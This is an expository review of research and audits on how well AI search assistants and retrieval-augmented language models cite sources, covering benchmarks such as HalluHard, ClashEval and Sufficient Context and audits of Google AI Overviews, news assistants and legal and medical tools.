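FACTS Search checks whether an answer is correct, while HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, checks whether the citations are sound, using longer answers in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an existing study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on scientific papers published up to 2023, half of them famous (over 1,000 citations) and half obscure (5 to 30). The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England.

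Each question starts a conversation. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested has to put a citation next to every factual claim. The team then samples up to five claims from each response. For each one, a model judge searches the web, opens the cited source in full, including PDF files, and answers two separate questions:

- **Does the reference exist as cited?** The check is strict. A real court case with the wrong year fails.
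- **Does the source back the claim?** Partial support counts as failure.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the correct paper, but the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time". A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. A response fails if it contains even one. To save money, the team used 100 of the opening questions in each of the other three fields.

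Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search and repeated the test with search for two of them. The rates of hallucination, in percent, were:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
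| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average error rate, from 60 percent to 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine, with a smaller gain in law and none in programming. For GPT, search halved errors in programming but did not reduce them in law, where they rose slightly, possibly by chance.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was at fault. Subtracting that from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't back them:

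| Research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Real reference, claim not backed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both models, as one would expect, since a model that has just opened a page doesn't have to produce its title from memory. But GPT attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often with search as without it, while Claude did so half as often. Readers could catch many of the errors made without search by looking up whether the reference exists, but they would have to read the source to catch most of the errors that remain with search.

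Part of the cause is that the models could not open PDF files directly from search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model may have seen only an abstract and guessed the rest. Claude cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT, so its better score may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, which may not be what a researcher wants.

Fan and colleagues measure whether Claude's claims are supported, so the 60 percent figure doesn't mean that 60 percent of what Claude said without search was false. Much of it was presumably correct but badly referenced, since few human experts could recite exact citations from memory either.

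The judge is better than the ones in FACTS Grounding, although the check on it was small. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten responses about research. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 97.0 percent of the references and 87.9 percent of the contents, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5 and 92.5 percent respectively. With this much disagreement, a rate near 30 percent could be several points off in either direction.

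In conversations about law, research and medicine, the error rate rose with each turn. Depending on the model, 4 to 20 percent of the bad references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. The prompt includes the model's own earlier answers, and the model has no reliable way of marking them as less trustworthy than a source. In programming conversations the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower ("fix this function") and left less room for invention.

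More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent with a medium amount and 25.7 percent with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44 and 47 percent at every setting. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for error.

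The test probably exaggerates the error rate of ordinary conversations, because its questions deliberately favour obscure material and typical users don't demand a citation for every sentence. It is closer to how a law student or a junior doctor might use such a system, and an unsupported citation could do real damage in their work.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the retriever's failures from the generator's by sorting questions according to whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Text is sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a working system could apply it before replying.

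Two of their examples show what they count as sufficient. Text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. Sufficient text can still be wrong, like the outdated article on Peru's president.

The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a model judge to sort questions in bulk. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. They then gave models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, 452 questions from FreshQA, a test of current facts, and 500 each from HotPotQA and Musique, whose questions often require combining several facts. In Musique, 55.4 percent of the questions came with insufficient text, even though the passages are a fixed part of that test. Some of the errors that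 earlier studies attributed to bad reading must therefore have been due to missing evidence.

The larger models did very well when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often made things up or declined even when the text contained the answer. Better retrieval would therefore help the larger models considerably but solve only part of the problem for the smaller ones.

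Leading models were right 35 to 62 percent of the time even with insufficient text. (The 40 percent assumed in the worked example above falls within this range.) Knowledge from training explains only part of this, because the effect remained after the team removed the questions that a model could answer with no text. An insufficient passage can still supply the one fact a model is missing. Suppose a model knows when George Harrison was born but not when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with only the release date is insufficient by the definition, but it lets that model give his age at the album's release correctly.

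A system that refused to answer whenever its passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead propose a small separate model that uses the sufficiency rating and the main model's confidence to decide whether to let an answer through. Among the questions that the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. An operator can set the threshold for answering higher for a medical assistant than for a quiz app. The team also tried training Mistral 3 on sufficiency labels, but although it declined more often, it gave fewer correct answers.

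All of these models are now several generations old and their exact rates are out of date, but newer models still tend to guess. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked recent models 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either obscure or fictitious. The models were fairly good at declining questions about the fictitious ones, but were more likely to guess about the obscure ones, such as when asked for the identifier of a real paper with six citations. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items leave just enough trace in the training text to prompt a guess. If so, models are most likely to guess on the questions where a search would help most.

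### False passages against trained-in knowledge

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how models respond when the retrieved text is false. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They first asked six models every question without the document to see how they answered on their own. Then they changed only the answer in the document and asked again with the altered text.

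The changes varied in size. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and years moved by up to a century. Name changes ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to ridiculous (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the original document gives as 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 without the document and 30 with it. When the document was changed to say 45, the model answered 45, but when it was changed to say 300, the model went back to 20. Its answer evidently depended on how plausible the retrieved dose was, and 45 was close enough to a plausible dose to be accepted.

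The table covers cases in which either the model or the document was right, but not both. Figures are percentages, and in the remaining cases the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: adopted the false one | Document right: adopted the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
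| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

Every model was much better at accepting a true document than at rejecting a false one. Retrieval requires some deference to documents, so this result does not simply show a flaw. When Lewis and colleagues swapped one year's Wikipedia for another, the model's answers about office-holders changed only because it relied on the new text over its own memory. A model that always relied on its memory would not be misled by false documents, but it also could not be updated with new ones.

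Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true documents equally often, but Claude accepted false ones about half as often as GPT-4o did. The trade-off therefore isn't fixed, and a model can become harder to mislead without rejecting more true documents.

Whether that kind of judgement is worth having depends on the corpus. Take only the disagreements in which one side is right, and suppose the document is the right side in a share s of them. A system that always follows the document is then correct with probability s. Claude Opus, using the rates in the table, is correct with probability

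0.901s + 0.585(1 − s).

Always following the retrieved text works as well as relying on Claude's judgement at s ≈ 0.86, and better above that. For GPT-4o the crossover is at about 0.77. A hospital that has vetted its own drug formulary is probably well above both figures and would do better with a model that always follows the retrieved text. For text from the open web, it is much less clear which approach is better.

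Wu and colleagues found that models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. Models also adopted altered values less often when they had been more confident at the start, as measured by the probability they gave to the words of their own answer. Using these probabilities to help choose between the two answers improved accuracy. The first finding means that small errors are the most likely to get through, and these are also the hardest for a human reader to spot. For example, a reader would notice an incorrect dose of 300 milligrams more easily than one of 45.

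These six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates should not be taken to describe current systems. The design also leaves out most of what a careful reader would use to spot an error. The models normally saw a single document from a respectable source, such as Wikipedia or a medical reference work, and nothing apart from the altered value hinted that anything was wrong. An agent that can open a second page may notice that the two disagree. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents per question. The models adopted the false value less often, but their overall accuracy fell because they more often gave an answer that was neither the document's nor their own.

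### Sources that disagree with each other

Real searches often return pages that contradict one another, and the tests described so far mostly avoid this problem. The FACTS raters accepted only questions with a single agreed answer. Fan and colleagues compare each claim with the source cited for it, so a model can do well by accurately citing only one side of a dispute. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient unless it also contains something that resolves the contradiction. For example, if one page describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another describes a Mia from California who plays volleyball, they are different people and the pages don't conflict. But when two studies disagree about the same drug, the text alone may not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

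*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studies which features of web pages influence a model's answer when the pages conflict. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages arguing for each answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein examined which features of a page were associated with a model giving that page's answer, and also edited pages to see whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people tend to care about, such as whether the page cites scientific references or keeps a neutral tone.

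The retriever has a similar weakness, because its scores don't measure truth. If the generator also relies mainly on relevance, it repeats the retriever's preference instead of correcting it, and a page written to match a popular question has an advantage at both stages. The models tested are from early 2024, so the finding may not hold for current ones. Nor would giving more weight to references and a calm tone necessarily make a model right more often, since plenty of bad health pages are full of references and a calm tone is easy to fake.

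In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan and colleagues propose that a model's response to differing sources should depend on why they differ. The model should combine complementary information, prefer newer pages to outdated ones, disregard pages that contain misinformation, and present conflicting opinions or research findings without choosing between them. Experts labelled search results by type of conflict, and the team compared models' responses with the behaviour each type calls for. The models often handled conflicts badly. Telling them to reason explicitly about a possible conflict before answering improved the responses a good deal, but many failures remained.

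That scheme is more useful than a single rule such as "trust the majority", because the majority may all be copying the same old figure. But it depends heavily on the model identifying the type of conflict correctly. The model will present a settled matter as open if it mistakes an outdated page for a dissenting opinion, and will leave out a view the reader should hear if it mistakes a dissenting opinion for misinformation. Informed people could disagree about which type of conflict the aspartame question involves. Identifying the type is harder when someone has chosen the documents for the stance they take, because the mix of pages then reflects that choice and not the state of the evidence.

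## Audits of search assistants and professional tools

An audit tests a finished product, such as ChatGPT's search mode or the summary at the top of Google's results page. The auditors send it questions and check its answers against the cited pages or a list of correct answers. They usually can't see which passages the system retrieved, so an audit is better at showing how often a product fails than why.

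Early audits found high failure rates. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the statements made by four generative search engines, according to *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In 2024, the center asked ChatGPT Search to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and it gave confident but wrong answers for 146. In 2025, a group of AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60 percent of the time, and Grok did so 94 percent of the time. The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

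Two audits from 2026 give a more current picture of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini models generate above ordinary search results. More than 2 billion people see them by Google's count, and many of those people never chose to ask an AI anything.

### Oumi's test for the *New York Times*

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI models, carried out the first audit at the request of the *New York Times*. It typed the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview gave the right answer, then used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each claim in the overview.

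The first two rows below come from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article. The third follows from them by multiplication. All figures are percentages.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 85 | 91 |
| Right answers not fully supported | 37 | 56 |
| Overviews both right and fully supported | 54 | 40 |

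Oumi's own figure for the last cell is 39 percent. Accuracy rose by six points, while the share of overviews a reader could fully confirm from the links fell by about fourteen. As in the worked example above, a model can use knowledge from training to give correct answers that its links don't support, and a stronger model probably has more of that knowledge. Longer overviews would also widen the gap between accuracy and support, because a single unsupported detail makes the whole overview fail.

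The two rows also measure different things. An overview counts as accurate if it answers the question correctly, even if its other claims are wrong, but as fully supported only if the cited text backs every claim. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives the example of an overview that has the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death, which still passes the accuracy check.

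Errors arise at different points in the pipeline. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. Its three links were to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. No generator could have produced a reliable answer from those pages. In another case, the model failed to follow the evidence it had retrieved. Google stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him.

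### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google responded that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) said that the study used one AI to grade another, and that its benchmark was old, full of errors and made up of questions unlike real Google searches.

The errors in the benchmark matter least. Google prefers a corrected version that keeps about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percent of each other. Errors in the answer key also have little effect on whether claims are judged to be supported, since HallOumi++ compares claims with the cited text without using the key.

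The objection to AI grading is stronger. Oumi checked its judges by hand and found that HallOumi made no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives, but the sample was only 25 accurate overviews. Outsiders can't repeat the check because Oumi hasn't released HallOumi++. Oumi also sells products, which its post about the audit promotes throughout. Still, the same judge graded both rounds. If it was too harsh, it could have inflated both the 37 and the 56 percent, but it wouldn't have produced the rise between them unless something in Gemini 3's writing made it err more often.

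Google's strongest objection concerns the choice of questions. SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains, so the failure rate is higher than for ordinary searches. This undermines the audit's most widely repeated figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The figure comes from applying the 9 percent error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, which wrongly assumes that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA and that every search produces an overview.

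### An audit of trending searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used software to collect trending US searches from Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and run them in a fresh browser with no history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest.

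A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into atomic claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the pages that each overview cited. It gave every claim one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited article reports this directly. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. A source gives that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
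| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One source gives 2024 and another 2023. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A source explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS. No cited page mentions AXS. |

Xu and colleagues count claims with either of the first two labels as supported, which gives 89 percent. Another 4.1 percent of claims conflict with at least one cited page, and the cited pages don't address the remaining 7.0 percent. The labels are open to dispute. The Oscars example was counted as supported even though its source is about a different year, and the *Good Grief* example was not, even though one of its sources backs it.

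The 11 percent figure may be too high for searches of this kind. The software didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up about 14 percent of the citations. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some pages also changed before the software reached them. In the Climate category, where most searches were about the weather, only 48 percent of claims passed, largely because the forecasts had changed by then.

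The figure could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. That is a good result, but only 40 of those verdicts were passes. If one in ten of the claims the judge passed were unsupported, the overall rate would be about 20 percent, and a sample of 40 would still contain two or fewer errors roughly one time in five.

According to the published labels, 41.9 percent of overviews had no unsupported claims. The average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim independently had an 89 percent chance of being supported, only 0.89¹³ ≈ 22 percent of overviews of that length would have no unsupported claims. Some of the difference is due to variation in length, but it also suggests that unsupported claims are concentrated in the worst overviews. In 2.7 percent of all overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported.

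Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources cited in overviews was largely independent of how well those sources supported the overviews' claims. A model can misread a Reuters article as easily as a blog post, so directing it to more credible sources would make the supported claims more trustworthy but do little to reduce the unsupported ones.

The audit also found that when the same search produced an overview on two dates, the text was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases. The two sets of cited pages had an average overlap of 0.16 on the measure Wong and colleagues used. Wong and colleagues found the same overlap between the pages Google cited on why a medical procedure is safe and those it cited on why the procedure is dangerous. Some of the difference they found may therefore have been ordinary variation, although sources on trending news presumably change faster than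 sources on biopsies.

### Political searches

Overviews appeared for 7.5 percent of searches in the Politics category and 9.6 percent in Law and Government, both below the average of 13.7 percent. Xu and colleagues connect this with Google's stated policy of caution on sensitive topics. The policy may well be the cause, but two other categories don't fit that pattern. Health is a sensitive topic and had a rate of 26.6 percent, while the rate for Travel and Transport was only 8.7 percent.

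Google can also change its policy without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues ran identical searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1 to 66 percent. Only half of the Covid answers in 2025 showed references, compared with 92 percent of answers on other subjects. The sample had just 74 Covid searches, but it covered more than 200 countries, and the jump is too big to be noise.

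When political overviews did appear, they scored well, with 93.7 percent of claims supported. But this score leaves out much of what people argue about in politics, because Xu and colleagues instructed the model that extracted the claims to skip opinions, value judgements, advice and normative statements. The model kept statements such as "the minister said the law would take effect in July", with the attribution, but it would have dropped a sentence calling the law unfair. If an overview repeated a critic's verdict as its own, as Perplexity did with the tribute to Chadwick Boseman, the audit would have no claim to check and the overview's score would not fall.

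That isn't a flaw in an audit of factual support, but it means the 93.7 percent figure doesn't measure how well Google handles political questions. The figure is also based on only 162 overviews.

### Why the two audits disagree

Oumi found that the cited text did not support 33 percent of claims. Xu and colleagues put that share at 11 percent for the same product in the same season.

| | Oumi (February 2026) | Xu and colleagues (March–April 2026) |
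|---|---|---|
| Searches | Obscure factual questions from SimpleQA | Trending searches, half of them about sport |
| Text used for checking | The cited fragments | The full text of all cited pages, except social media |
| Model judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Unsupported claims | About 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39%, counting only those with the right answer | 41.9% |

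A good part of the gap probably comes from the text used for checking. A link in an AI Overview often leads to a particular passage, which the browser highlights. Oumi compared the claims with only those passages and the page's title and address, and left out overviews whose passages it couldn't locate. If the passage gives the year of a treaty and the next paragraph gives the city, a claim about the city fails Oumi's test but passes the other. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have read more than the passages. Oumi's figure is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the links and reading the highlighted lines, while the other figure is closer to what someone would find by reading about eight web pages in full.

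The searches matter too. A match played last night has dozens of articles about it, all covering the same few facts. SimpleQA includes questions on subjects such as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a search may find one relevant page and the model has more gaps to fill from memory. The effect of the judges is harder to estimate, since neither team graded the other's overviews. Running both judges on one set of overviews, once with fragments and once with full pages, would answer most of the question at little cost.

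The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, the two audits found problems in nearly the same share of overviews, even though they differ widely in the share of claims they found unsupported. If all overviews were of similar length, those with a problem would have had more than half their claims unsupported in Oumi's audit and about a fifth in the other. This would be expected if fragments are the main cause, because a fragment that is too short leaves several claims unsupported at once.

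### Whether the cited sources are credible

The auditors also disagree about the quality of the websites that Google's AI Overviews cite. Aral and colleagues found that the overviews cite significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than appear in the ordinary results for the same search, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse.

Both teams relied on published ratings of whole websites. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates sites as high, medium or low credibility, and combined the medium and low groups. The ratings covered only 18.7 percent of the sites in the overviews and 20.8 percent of those in the ordinary results, so the finding does not cover about four-fifths of the sources. In the same data, overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than the ordinary results did, with the same limitation.

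Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters gets 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The score was available for 60 percent of the links in overviews and 49 percent of those on the first page of results. The average was 0.73 for the overviews and 0.61 for the first page, and the overviews scored higher in all 19 categories.

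Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier finding may have arisen because the rating it used has only a few levels. Their own checks make this doubtful, because when they repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, overviews still did much better. The measure alone therefore can't explain the dispute, which makes the other differences between the studies more likely explanations. Aral and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and 2025, mostly outside the United States, using old collections of search queries instead of current trends.

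Xu and colleagues also limited the comparison to links covered by two other rating lists, which include a different range of websites. The overviews' advantage on the team's own score then shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01, and one of the other lists showed no significant difference. The most likely reason is social media, which made up 41 percent of the links on the first page but only 14 percent of those in overviews. Google's overviews seem to filter out many Facebook and YouTube links, but there is little sign that they choose better or worse ordinary news sites than the search results do.

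Nearly 30 percent of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. These sites scored slightly higher than the rest, so they don't raise concerns about quality. But Google says overviews draw on top web results, and a reader who scrolls down to check an overview will often not find its sources in those results.

### What different systems cite and what they use

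Other systems search differently from Google. Huang and colleagues sent 1,000 real search queries on each of 11 topics to GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, to Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews, and to a Perplexity search tool running a Grok model. They listed the 100 websites each system cited most.

Google's overviews and its ordinary results had 68 percent of these websites in common. GPT's list overlapped with either of Google's by only about a quarter. GPT took almost none of its citations from social media and 27 percent from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10 percent for Google. It typically cited three sources per answer, while Google's overviews averaged seven. Two people who ask different assistants the same question may therefore read summaries of largely different parts of the web without being able to tell.

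A list of citations also doesn't show how much each source contributed. Huang and colleagues broke a sample of the answers into single statements and estimated what share of them each cited page supported. In Google's overviews, that share was 22 percentage points lower for forum and social media pages than for the average page cited alongside them. For Wikipedia pages, it was about 5 points higher. A Reddit thread cited next to an encyclopedia article may have contributed almost nothing to an overview that appears to draw on both ordinary people and experts.

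Google's overviews also under-used pages with a negative tone, by 14 points. If this holds up, it could matter for questions about a product's faults or a policy's failures. The researchers also report that long pages got more weight than short ones, but that this effect mostly disappeared when they changed how they combined scores from different parts of a page. This is a reason to treat the study's smaller differences with some caution.

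Huang and colleagues found that hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of GPT's text without search, 1.5 percent with search, and 1.0 percent of the text in Google's overviews. Words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never", also fell, from 1.0 percent to 0.7 and 0.5 percent. The balance shifted only modestly towards certainty, less than the researchers suggest when they conclude that search strips out expressions of doubt while preserving expressions of confidence.

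Less hedging isn't necessarily bad either. An answer that takes a film's release date from a retrieved page doesn't need a "perhaps". Answers are overconfident if the pages they cite hedge where they don't. The study compares the systems' answers only with one another, so it doesn't establish whether they are overconfident. Comparing answers with their sources would be worthwhile for medical and political searches, where dropping a "may" can change the meaning of a claim.

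### News assistants

The largest audit by human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added a slant that the cited article didn't have.

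They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 percent. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent.

This study is especially useful because its graders assessed questions of judgement that automatic checks of atomic claims leave out. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant faults in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 18 percent of answers about whether Türkiye is in the European Union, 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Part of the difference is due to fast-moving news, since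 answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar were almost as bad. But the facts about Orbán weren't changing quickly. The EBU and BBC said the Orbán faults arose from the difficulty of separating fact from opinion and attributing claims to the people who made them.

One of Gemini's answers combined several of these faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comedy segment from the station, presented the jokes as reporting, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Gemini had found a real segment from a respected broadcaster and reported much of its wording, but failed to identify it as comedy.

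The graders worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were summarising, and those organisations want more control over how AI companies use their work. The organisations also told the assistants to use their journalism where possible, an instruction few members of the public would give. This might explain some of the "significant" ratings in borderline cases, but it doesn't explain figures this large.

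On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent. All of these results date from May and June 2025, several generations of models ago, so they are weak evidence about today's assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. The pattern across questions may be less out of date than the percentages. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes newer tests in which chatbots got the facts right but still failed on context and judgement, to the point of subtly legitimising conspiracy theories.

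### Legal and medical tools

Professional tools search a narrower and better corpus than the open web, so one would expect them to do better. The best-known test of this is *Hallucination-free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues examined legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The products gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. They did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but fell well short of the marketing claim questioned in the paper's title, that such tools are free of hallucinations.

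A database of real judgments can largely prevent a tool from citing cases that don't exist, but it can't stop the tool from misstating what a real case decided. Fan and colleagues found a failure rate of about a third for legal claims, which isn't directly comparable with the error rates Magesh and colleagues reported, because it counts claims instead of answers and comes from general assistants on the open web. The products in the Magesh study are now old, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to the tools lawyers use today.

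In medicine, the main precedent is SourceCheckup, a 2025 automated method for checking whether the references in medical answers support them. Aral and colleagues summarise its clinician-validated results. Even for one of the best systems, the sources did not support roughly 30 percent of individual claims, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such claim. Between about 50 and 90 percent of responses lacked complete support, depending on the system.

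Later figures for health vary enormously:

| Test | Material | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup (2025) | Medical answers from a leading system with web access | About 30% |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | Questions based on clinical guidelines, with web search | 29% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 49% (GPT-5.2-thinking) |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Trending health searches on Google | 5% |

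Fan and colleagues set a harder test and marked it more strictly, so these results don't show that Google's overviews are six times as reliable as Claude. The last row is based on 74 overviews of whatever health topics people in the United States were looking up that spring, and a claim passed if any cited page supported it even loosely. The second row is closer to the situation of a doctor checking a treatment guideline, and the third is closer to that of someone looking up a celebrity's illness.

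Health answers that are well supported by their sources can still be unsafe because of what they omit, as Wong and colleagues argued. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Hu and colleagues of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy. It compared AI Overviews with Featured Snippets, the boxes in which Google quotes a passage from a single page. The two can appear together in the same results, but they disagreed on 33 percent of searches, and both rarely included medical safeguards.

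### The missing comparison with people

Hardly any of these audits measured how well people do without the assistant. The Decoder points out that the Oumi audit doesn't show whether users would have got better answers from the ordinary search results, and that websites contain errors too. A 9 percent error rate is bad if a person with a search engine and five minutes would be wrong 3 percent of the time, but good if that person would be wrong 20 percent of the time. For questions as obscure as SimpleQA's, 20 percent seems at least as plausible as 3 percent.

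The figures on support also lack a human baseline. Xu and colleagues could have run their judge on newspaper articles or Wikipedia entries and their cited sources, which would show how often careful human writers make claims that their references don't fully back. The EBU and BBC could have mixed in answers written by journalists, without telling the graders which were which. Magesh and colleagues compared legal tools with GPT-4, not with lawyers working to a deadline. Without such comparisons, readers can use the audits to rank products and track them over time, but not to decide whether to stop using them.

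A test from August 2026 does include an alternative, though it is ordinary search rather than a person. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results fared worse. Unlike a search engine, which simply lists the copies of a false story it finds, a chatbot can tell the user that the story is false.

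## Field tests of which sources get cited

The guarantee holds only if the cited pages are true and current, but few studies fact-check those pages one by one. Researchers have mostly looked at which sites the systems cite, who can publish on those sites, and whether known falsehoods get through.

### Who can publish on the most-cited sites

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, four from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six Chinese. The questions covered product comparisons, technical details, news, and matters of experience and opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

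Each platform's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5 percent (DeepSeek) and 70.8 percent (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. The top-20 lists of any two platforms typically had only six or seven sites in common. Ownership explains some of the difference between platforms. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4 percent of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share on other platforms.

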